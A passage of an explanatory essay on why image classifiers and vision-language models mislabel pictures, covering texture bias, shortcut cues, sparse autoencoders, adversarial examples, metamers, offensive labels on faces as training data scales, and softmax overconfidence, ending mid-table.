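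The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape choices ÷ (shape choices + texture choices)

When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while the four networks tested chose it between 17% and 43% of the time. ResNet-50, one of the four, labelled a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue to the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs, so the preference for texture must have come largely from those photographs. Relying on texture works well on ordinary ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's shape, still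 had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. A network with the same restriction, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, did so for 10%.

These results are dated, because the four networks are from 2012 to 2015. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for three later models: an open version of CLIP, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters (ViT-22B), and Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures.

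| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Imagen | 99% |

Wolff and colleagues trace Imagen's score to the model shrinking every picture first, which blurs away fine texture, so the score is less impressive than it looks. These three models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may score differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another way to raise the score, by training on pictures that change roughly as a child's eyesight does.

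It isn't clear how much a high shape bias means, because the formula leaves out every image on which the network chose neither cue. A network that picked the shape on 40 images, the texture on 10 and neither on the other 1,230 would score 80%, close to the retrained ResNet-50's score.

The images have problems too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the "texture" half of a mixture also carries colour and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) uses white contours to mark places where the shape of the texture's object is still visible. A network that answers "clock" for an aeroplane with clock texture may therefore have detected parts of actual clocks. The 2025 paper adds that answering by clicking on icons may have encouraged people to match shapes.

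Style transfer also covers the background with the texture, so the texture usually fills more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures does, though the networks had learned nothing new about shape. Some of the gain from 22% to 81% may likewise come from ignoring texture better rather than representing shape better. The original comparison still supports the narrower claim that, on the same images, older networks followed the surface patterns while people followed the outline.

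### Pastures, cameras and a source tag

A network can also name an object using a cue outside the object. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with what the label means. Relying on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

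The best-known example in computer vision is the cow on the beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five tags didn't include "cow". One got only tags such as "water" and "beach", and the other got "mammal" as well. Three photographs can't establish that the service recognised cows by grass, though they suggest it, because the cows also differ between the pictures and nobody put the same cow on both backgrounds.

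The same researchers did measure the effect of place, using wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras and tested it on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from nine others. The animals were of the same 15 kinds, in similar proportions overall. These are the shares of pictures it labelled wrongly:

| Pictures | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
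|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19% | 41% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping images to the animal halved the gap in error rates between new and familiar cameras, from 22 percentage points to 11. But a classifier trained on crops still made more than twice as many errors at new cameras as at familiar ones, which suggests that the background was not the whole problem. A crop also keeps the lighting, the type of camera and the angle from which the animal appears, along with some of the background, so the classifier may have learned what a coyote looks like from one particular camera.

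With horses, researchers identified the shortcut exactly. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were good at recognising horses. To see why, the researchers traced each score for "horse" backwards through the classifier, dividing it at every step among the numbers that had contributed to it. At the end, each pixel p has a share R_p, and the shares add up to the score f(x) for the picture x:

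R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

The shares can be coloured in to form a heatmap of the picture. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that credited the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag and pictures of other things rarely did, but apparently nobody had noticed this in years of use.

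A heatmap alone could mislead, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Most horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier must have had other ways to recognise them. Grouping its heatmaps with a program showed that the classifier also used the horse with its rider, and the wooden hurdles of showjumping. Its learned category therefore mixed things people would accept as evidence of a horse, such as the animal itself, with things they wouldn't.

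The neural network also relied on a shortcut, treating plain blue padding at the edges of a picture as evidence of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and the padding in aeroplane pictures was usually blue like the sky beside it. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, and found it only when the program grouped the heatmaps.

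### One unit for cats and cars

A heatmap shows where in a picture the evidence for a label lies, but not which features the network detects there. To identify those features, researchers study the network's units, the individual numbers it computes between pixels and label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the units of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They looked at the photographs that gave each unit its highest values, and used a computer to generate images that raised the value further.

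Many units have a simple description. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and one responds to dogs' heads seen from any direction. But a unit labelled 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The computer-built images for this unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against a subtle resemblance between them, such as headlights that look like eyes.

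Olah and colleagues suggest that networks save space by spreading each feature over several units, an arrangement they call superposition. Suppose one unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, and another to cat faces and bicycle wheels. High values in both indicate a cat face, although neither unit could identify one by itself. If networks work this way, a single unit often has no single meaning.

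A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating features that share units. It is a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. The larger network turns a picture into a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into another list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(A(x − b)) and x̂ = Bz + b

A and B are tables of adjustable numbers, b is a list of adjustable numbers, and σ sets low values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of z at zero, for example by allowing only 32 nonzero entries for any picture. Each entry of z is a feature. Because z usually has more entries than x, cat faces and car fronts no longer have to share an entry.

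*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to vision transformers and argues that explanations of a network should be testable by intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an intervention in which changing one feature in the vision part of a model, while leaving the language part unchanged, could make the model mention a concept or stop mentioning it. The feature must therefore affect the answer, not just be active when the concept is present.

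Naming a feature is harder than changing it. To name one, people usually look at the images that activate it most and describe what those images have in common. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), this can fail when a feature doesn't correspond to any one place in the image.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) avoided this guesswork by starting from concepts that people had already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activity of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network that learns from images alone. One set of photographs showed birds, labelled with details such as wing colour or belly pattern, and the other showed everyday scenes with the objects named.

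For each labelled concept, they looked for the features whose activity best matched the labels. The measure was F₁, which combines precision and recall:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An autoencoder often divides what people call one attribute into several features. Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than the best single feature. For example, suppose that 100 birds have striped bellies and that one feature is active for 40 of them and no others. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 40% and its F₁ is 57%. If a second feature is active only for a different 40 of these birds, the two together have a recall of 80% and an F₁ of 89%.

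On the birds, even the groups scored well below a simple classifier that learned each attribute directly from CLIP's numbers. Some gap is to be expected, because the classifier learned from labels and the autoencoders didn't. But the comparison shows that CLIP's numbers contained the information and that the autoencoders had not isolated much of it. Objects in everyday scenes matched better than details of birds, probably because there were fewer objects to match and they were easier to tell apart.

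A match can also be a coincidence, as with the horse tag. If birds with striped bellies tend to have short beaks, a feature for short beaks will match the label "striped belly". To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one thing at a time, such as giving a plain bird a striped belly, and counted how often the matched features switched on or off as they should. Features from untrained autoencoders hardly ever did, while those from trained ones did so more often. In one common type of autoencoder, adding features improved the match with the bird labels up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger set offers more chances to find a feature that fits the labels by accident.

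Sparse autoencoders find features in vision models that people can name, and some of these features control the model's output. But the names fit the features only loosely, and each name is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the image.

### Patterns that look like nothing

A computer can search the space of all possible images, not just photographs, for ones that activate a label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps any that the network gives a higher confidence for some label than every earlier image. They tried it on AlexNet and on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Some runs changed individual pixels and produced images that looked like television static. Others changed a formula that generated the image and produced regular patterns.

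The digit network was soon 99.99% confident that patches of static were particular digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, and reached 99% confidence for only 45 of its 1,000 labels. With regular patterns, its median confidence across all the labels was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, though hardly anyone would have guessed the labels from the patterns.

Confidence of this kind is a comparison between labels. In the last step, the network turns the scores s for its labels into shares that add up to 100%:

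confidence in label i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s₁₀₀₀))

If one label scores 17 and the other 999 score 0, the confidence is over 99.99%. The formula uses only these scores, so a closed-set network can be this confident even when the image doesn't resemble a photograph of anything. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such a network learns where the boundaries between its categories lie, and an image can be far from every boundary while also being far from every real example.

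The patterns did, however, contain features associated with their labels. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" had orange against blue. Many repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. The pattern for "remote control" had more rows of buttons than a real remote, so the network had evidently learned that buttons count in favour of that label without learning how many there should be or where. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, gave about 64% of the patterns the same label, usually with less confidence.

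One remedy is to add the patterns to the training pictures under their own label. Adding 9,000 of them lowered the median confidence that new patterns could reach on ImageNet labels from 88% to 12%. The remedy failed on the digit network, even after 15 rounds of finding new patterns and retraining.

The success on ImageNet was also limited. Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of generator, and it put 45 of them in the new category. It seems to have learned to recognise the generator's images rather than to tell when an image shows no object.

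### Small changes that flip a label

Researchers can also start from an ordinary photograph and search for the smallest change that alters the network's label. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a change too slight for people to see switched the label from "lion" to "library". Many researchers thought such altered images, called adversarial examples, were glitches caused by too little data or by the strange geometry of images with thousands of pixels.

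Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes alter something real. Take two categories, and let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f turns a picture x into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent has made the worst small change δ to each picture:

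average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Many features that are useful for classifying pictures might not be robust to small, deliberate changes. Suppose a picture consists of 3,000 brightness values, and each value is on average one step brighter than the overall mean in cat pictures and one step darker in dog pictures. If the values vary independently by about 20 steps from picture to picture, any single value is a poor guide to the animal, but their sum separates cats from dogs with over 99% accuracy. An opponent could darken every value in a cat picture by two steps, which nobody would notice, and the sum would then indicate "dog" as strongly as it had indicated "cat".

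To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each picture very slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then recorded that label as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

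| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each category always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, with random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations strengthened slightly. The last row rules this out. In that dataset, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned the visible features of dogs would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the invisible alterations that is also present in unaltered photographs of cats.

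That is good evidence that networks use real regularities that people don't see. It also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since they have learned the same regularities from the same kind of data. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because researchers have also built adversarial examples from which a new network can learn nothing useful. The alterations aren't always meaningless to people either. People can guess a machine's label for many adversarial images at better than chance, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

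None of this is surprising if training rewards only correct labels, because a faint pattern that predicts "cat" is then as useful for classification as a pair of ears.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples depend on differences that a network responds to and people miss, but a network may also be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such differences using images they call model metamers, after the term in colour research for physically different lights that look identical.

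To make a metamer of a photograph, a program runs the photograph through the network and records the values of all the units at one stage. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image produces nearly the same values at that stage. Every later stage depends only on that stage's output, so the later stages also respond as they did to the photograph, and the network gives the metamer the same label. If the network were insensitive only to differences that don't affect what people recognise, people would recognise every metamer, whatever noise the program started from.

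Feather and colleagues asked people to assign photographs and metamers to one of 16 categories. Metamers matched at an early stage looked much like the original photographs. Those matched at the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people identified them at close to the chance rate of about 6%. This was true of all ten networks in the first two experiments, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. It was also true of networks trained without any labels, so labels don't explain the result. Texture doesn't explain it either, because training on the repainted ImageNet didn't make the metamers any easier to recognise.

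What did help was adversarial training. At each step, the training procedure looks for the small change to each picture that harms the network most, and then adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. In symbols, it minimises

average of [highest loss on (x + δ, y)]

where the loss measures how far the network is from the correct label y, and δ is again a small change. Networks trained this way resist adversarial examples much better, though not completely. By the account of Ilyas and colleagues, they do so because they have had to give up features that a small change can reverse. This can cost accuracy on ordinary photographs, since those features were useful.

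People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of ordinary networks, but still much less often than photographs. Training with random changes instead of the most harmful ones had no such benefit. Making an ordinary network's metamers smoother helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training did.

Ilyas and colleagues had already found something similar by almost the same procedure. They adjusted randomly chosen photographs until each one's features, in a network's last stage before the label, matched those of a target photograph, then trained new networks on the results. When the features came from an adversarially trained network, ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to adversarial examples. When the features came from an ordinary network, the adjusted pictures still looked more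 like the starting photographs than the targets, and the network trained on them had almost no resistance.

A network that better resists small changes to an image does not necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no reliable relation between how well a network resisted attacks and how often people recognised its metamers. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant. The one that smoothed its signals before discarding detail had much more recognisable metamers than the one whose first stage imitated the brain's visual cortex.

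Much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. Other networks usually failed to recognise the same metamers that people did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adjusted one image to match several networks, switching between them every few steps. Late-stage metamers of a single network were again unrecognisable, but with a suitable search procedure, metamers matched to several networks could look natural, and people could tell what they showed.

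## Do false labels become rarer as training data grows?

Many of the networks in these experiments learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Newer models learn from billions of captioned pictures, and most of the earlier mistakes on ordinary photographs have disappeared. Models with larger training sets also make fewer errors on unusual pictures, though often still more than people do. Results are more mixed for insulting labels on photographs of people, an especially harmful kind of error. In some tests, models now almost never give people animal labels, but one large model applied the label "criminal" more often when its training data grew.

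### Ordinary photographs

The 1,000 ImageNet categories are still a standard test, and vision-language models can sort images into them without training on the ImageNet labels. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that the original CLIP scores well below all the newer models it was compared with, which get 83% to 85% right.

On a cleaned version of the test set, the newer models get 91% to 93% right. The error rate of SigLIP 2, a 2025 model, drops from 15% on the original test set to 7% on the cleaned one, so about half of its apparent mistakes seem to come from faults in the test. Some of the rest are probably confusions between similar dog breeds.

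### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are two widely used collections of harder photographs. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and places, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older network mislabelled. Models trained on web-scale data do far better on both than networks trained only on ImageNet. Some of the gain on ImageNet-A would have come even if the newer models made just as many mistakes overall, because a network that makes different mistakes from the older one will score higher on photographs chosen because the older one mislabelled them.

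Another way to make a picture hard is to put the object in misleading surroundings, like the cow on the beach. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models this way, using a test called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background, with another object beside it. The car is a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. The other object is also urban or rural, such as a traffic light or a cow.

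This makes eight combinations. A model's score is its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination it handles worst. A model that is right 90% of the time on seven combinations and 30% of the time on the eighth averages 82.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%. The researchers also used worst-group accuracy for a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the worst group is usually blond men.

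They then ranked the models by score, by number of parameters and by size of training set, and calculated the correlations between the rankings.

| | ImageNet | Hair colour, worst group | Car type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Bigger models do better on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet but not on the misplaced cars in UrbanCars, while more training data goes with better scores on all three tests. The pattern for model size holds when only size varies. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model did better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it did better 12 times and worse 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

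The effect of data size is harder to isolate, because people also collected and filtered the training sets differently. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion pairs had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone. The two averages seem to cover different model designs, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but comparisons within the same design also tend to favour filtered data.

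A high ImageNet score doesn't ensure high worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86%, 74% and 31% on UrbanCars. Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time, so the third model did worse than chance on at least one combination of car and surroundings. This doesn't necessarily mean that the background misled it. A model that called nearly every car a truck would also have low worst-group accuracy, because it would fail on compact cars against any background.

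### Objects in fragments

A picture can also be unusual because most of the object is missing. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) turned photographs of 48 everyday objects into outlines, then replaced them with separate dots or short line segments. They made nine versions of each, with between 12% and 100% of the maximum number of pieces. Fifty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from 12 names, such as "banana", "boot" and "lamp", so guessing would be right 8% of the time.

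The researchers gave the same task to more than a thousand networks. Some could answer with their ImageNet labels, which the researchers converted into the 12 names. Every network also took the test with a new final step, trained on 120 other pictures broken up in the same way. People had only 24 practice trials, with other kinds of object. The curves that the researchers fitted to the results give roughly these accuracies:

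| Pieces shown | People | Networks with a new final step | Networks using ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

When very little of the outline was left, people were no better than the networks with a new final step. As more pieces appeared, people improved much faster.

The size of the training set, which ranged from about 500 images to 5 billion, accounts for most of the wide differences in accuracy between the networks. Across 1,038 networks with a new final step, training set size had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, which corresponds to about two thirds of the variation. The amount of computation per image had a correlation of 0.33, and the type of network mattered little. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 of the networks themselves, many on smaller and larger portions of the same collections. The amount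 of data was therefore likely responsible for the differences at the lower end of the range, but the largest collections also differ from one another in ways other than size.

Even so, people were more accurate than these networks. Across all the pictures, including the intact photographs, people were right 59% of the time on average, and the best person was right 73% of the time. The best network with a new final step reached 55%, and the best one using ImageNet labels reached 36%. Without extra training, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did nearly as well as people, so newer models may now match them.

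People recognise objects more easily from line segments, which show the direction of the outline, than from dots. Networks trained on more data also tended to show a larger advantage for segments, closer to that of people. Training small networks directly on fragments raised their shape bias above that of the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, but slightly reduced their accuracy on ordinary colour photographs.

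### Faces labelled as animals

OpenAI tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, for mistakes like Google Photos' "gorilla" label. The test appears in the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues discuss it further in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021). CLIP labelled 10,000 photographs of faces, choosing from 14 combinations of race and gender, four animal labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

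| Group | Animal label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces an animal label, and it did so almost twice as often for Black people as for any other group. The rate was also high, about 14%, for people aged 20 or under. None of the labels described a child, so Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list. The share of 10- to 19-year-olds with an animal or crime label then fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The model had not changed, so these rates depend partly on which other labels are on the list.

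*DataComp* (2023) repeated the test with two newer models of the same type, whose training pictures came from a pool of 12.8 billion. The models gave an animal label to at most 0.1% of any group. *DataComp* tested animal and crime labels separately, but that can't explain the improvement, because a model is more likely to choose an animal label when there are fewer alternatives. Filtering may explain part of the improvement, since the paper compared ways to select good training data. One model still gave crime labels to a significant share of people, and the other often gave them to an even larger share.

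### The label "criminal"

To isolate the effect of more data, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared models that shared a design but were trained on different amounts. The models came from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-style models. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and others on LAION-2B, which has 2 billion. The models labelled portraits of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt, choosing among CLIP's seven animal and crime labels and one new label, "human being".

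The abstract says that animal labels became less likely with more data. The results put their scores close to zero for both datasets, although the same paragraph then says that the models chose these labels for people, which doesn't fit. The change in the probability of "criminal" is clearer, and its direction depended on the size of the model:

| Design | Parameters | Black men | Latino men |
|---|---|---|---|
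| ViT-B | About 150 million | −20% | −47% |
| ViT-L | 428 million | +65% | +69% |

Across all groups, the probability fell by an average of a third in the smaller model designs and rose by 37.5% in the larger one. Birhane's earlier *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found a similar rise for women. "Criminal" was the top label for 41% of Black women's faces with the larger dataset, up from 21% with the smaller one.

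These results call for caution because hardly anyone would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the only harmless label was at a disadvantage. Its average score in the 2023 test was only 0.19, even with the smaller dataset. Models may also associate the portraits with police photographs, though this wouldn't explain why they apply the false label more often to Black and Latino faces than to White and Asian ones.

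The scoring also magnifies small differences. It uses the same formula as an ImageNet network's confidence, but first multiplies the similarity between the picture and each label's text by 100. A label with a similarity 0.02 higher than another's therefore gets a score about seven times as high (e² ≈ 7.4). Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or choosing other labels, could reverse the results. They add that differences in training, such as the number of passes through the data, probably affected the results too.

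Only four of the 14 models tested had learned from the larger dataset, and only one of those was a ViT-L. The larger dataset was also filtered less strictly. Its curators kept pictures whose similarity to their captions was at least 0.28, compared with 0.3 for the smaller dataset. The rise in "criminal" labels may therefore come from the looser filtering, or from something peculiar to that one ViT-L. But the results are evidence against the idea that five times as much data will reliably make such labels rarer.

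Al Sahili, Patras and Purver compared CLIP with OpenCLIP in *Data Matters Most* (2025) to separate the effects of model size, amount of data and source of data. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their race skew. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters most.

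More training data can correct a model's errors about what is in a picture while also teaching it people's prejudices. A photograph of a face is good evidence that its subject is not a gorilla, but it can't show whether that person has committed a crime. People judge character from faces anyway, and a model can learn to do the same from the captions they write. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that the structure of CLIP models' biased impressions of faces was more like that of people's when the models had been trained on more data.

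### What the newest models get wrong

Apart from GPT-4o, these studies provide little evidence about the large commercial models that people now use to ask questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent ones on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and 316 of the questions include a picture. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

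The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, while people who answered the original question in each group were right 91% of the time. The models did less well on consistency, which required answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each. The top five did this for 86% of the groups on average. Even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

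Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so these figures don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their failures didn't affect which questions were kept, but they may still share weaknesses with the earlier models.

A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. Some of this reflects the exam itself, since 58% of the questions include pictures. But even if all the other errors were on questions without pictures, questions with pictures would still have produced about twice as many errors per question as those without.

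The visual questions cover colours, numbers of objects, written words, charts, and where things are or what an arrow points to. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. A model can miscount the mugs while recognising each one as a mug. The most common causes of error were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element about 40% of the time. The exam has no category for naming objects or for seeing faces that aren't there.

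Newer versions also do better on these tasks. GPT-6 Astra was fully consistent on 74% of the groups in the exam's vision category, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 90%. Claude Fable went from 30% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The companies changed more than the training data between versions, so the gains can't be attributed to data alone. Longer reasoning before answering helps much less with vision than with mathematics. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

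## Why do some false labels survive more data?

The false labels that remain after training on billions of pictures have several causes, and more pictures of the same kind help with only some of them. Extra data improves recognition of things that were rare in the training set, though ever more slowly. It can't add a missing category to a classifier's fixed list of labels. It also does little to correct a model's mistakes about what is absent from a picture, because captions seldom mention what isn't there. If people have labelled statues of dogs as dogs, more labels from the same people will teach a network to do the same.

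### A list with no right answer

A closed-set classifier uses softmax to turn its scores into confidences. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all the labels. AlexNet did this with the patterns that fooled it.

Suppose a classifier's only labels are "human", "animal" and "cartoon", and it scores them 2, 1 and 0 for an electrical socket that looks like a face. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the confidence in "human" is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 67%. Adding an "other" label with a score of 3 increases the total by 20.09 and lowers the confidence in "human" to 24%, although its score is still 2.

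| Label | Score | Confidence without "other" | Confidence with "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 67% | 24% |
| Animal | 1 | 24% | 9% |
| Cartoon | 0 | 9% | 3% |
| Other | 3 | – | 64% |

The confidences depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same confidences as 2, 1 and 0. The 67% therefore doesn't mean that the socket looks much like a human. More photographs of humans, animals and cartoons may change the scores, but the three confidences will still add up to 100%.

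Adding "other" to the list helps only if the classifier gives it a high score for the right pictures. If "other" scored −2, the classifier would still give the socket a 66% probability of being "human". CLIP began to assign "other" sensibly when researchers described the label in terms of concrete things, such as textures and household objects. A classifier that learns from labelled pictures needs examples instead, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't on the list.

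### Confidence far from the training pictures

A network can be almost certain of its label for a picture unlike any it has learned from. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a common type of network, whose units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero (an operation called ReLU).

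Take any picture x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. At first, some units switch between zero and a positive value. There are only finitely many combinations of units that are on and off, and the geometry of these networks means that a combination can't come back once α has left it behind. Past some value of α, therefore, no unit switches again. From then on the network is a fixed chain of additions and multiplications, and each label's score follows a straight line:

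score for label k = α × w_k + a_k

Here w_k is how fast the score grows in this direction and a_k is a constant. Unless two labels tie for the fastest growth, the fastest label's lead grows without limit, and softmax turns a large lead into near certainty. If three labels grow at rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the constants are zero, confidence in the leading label is 37% at α = 1, 67% at α = 10 and over 99.99% at α = 100.

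This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so more data doesn't remove the problem. But the proof assumes that input values can grow without limit, and pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to real pictures, so they also tested four networks trained on small pictures. They scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the range of a real picture. More than 98% of the results still had a confidence above 95%. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind many newer models.

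*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as pictures become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing any picture. With ten equally common labels, that guess is 10% for each, so an unusual picture can leave the network suitably unsure. If 95% of the training pictures showed a person, though, the guess would be "person" with 95% confidence.

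Hein and colleagues also tried to teach networks to be unsure. During training, they mixed real photographs with an equal number of noise pictures, and rewarded the network for spreading its confidence evenly when it saw noise. This works much like an "other" label that has noise as its examples. In a stricter version, a program first altered each noise picture slightly to make the network as confident as possible. These are the average confidences of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels:

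| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise added | Altered noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
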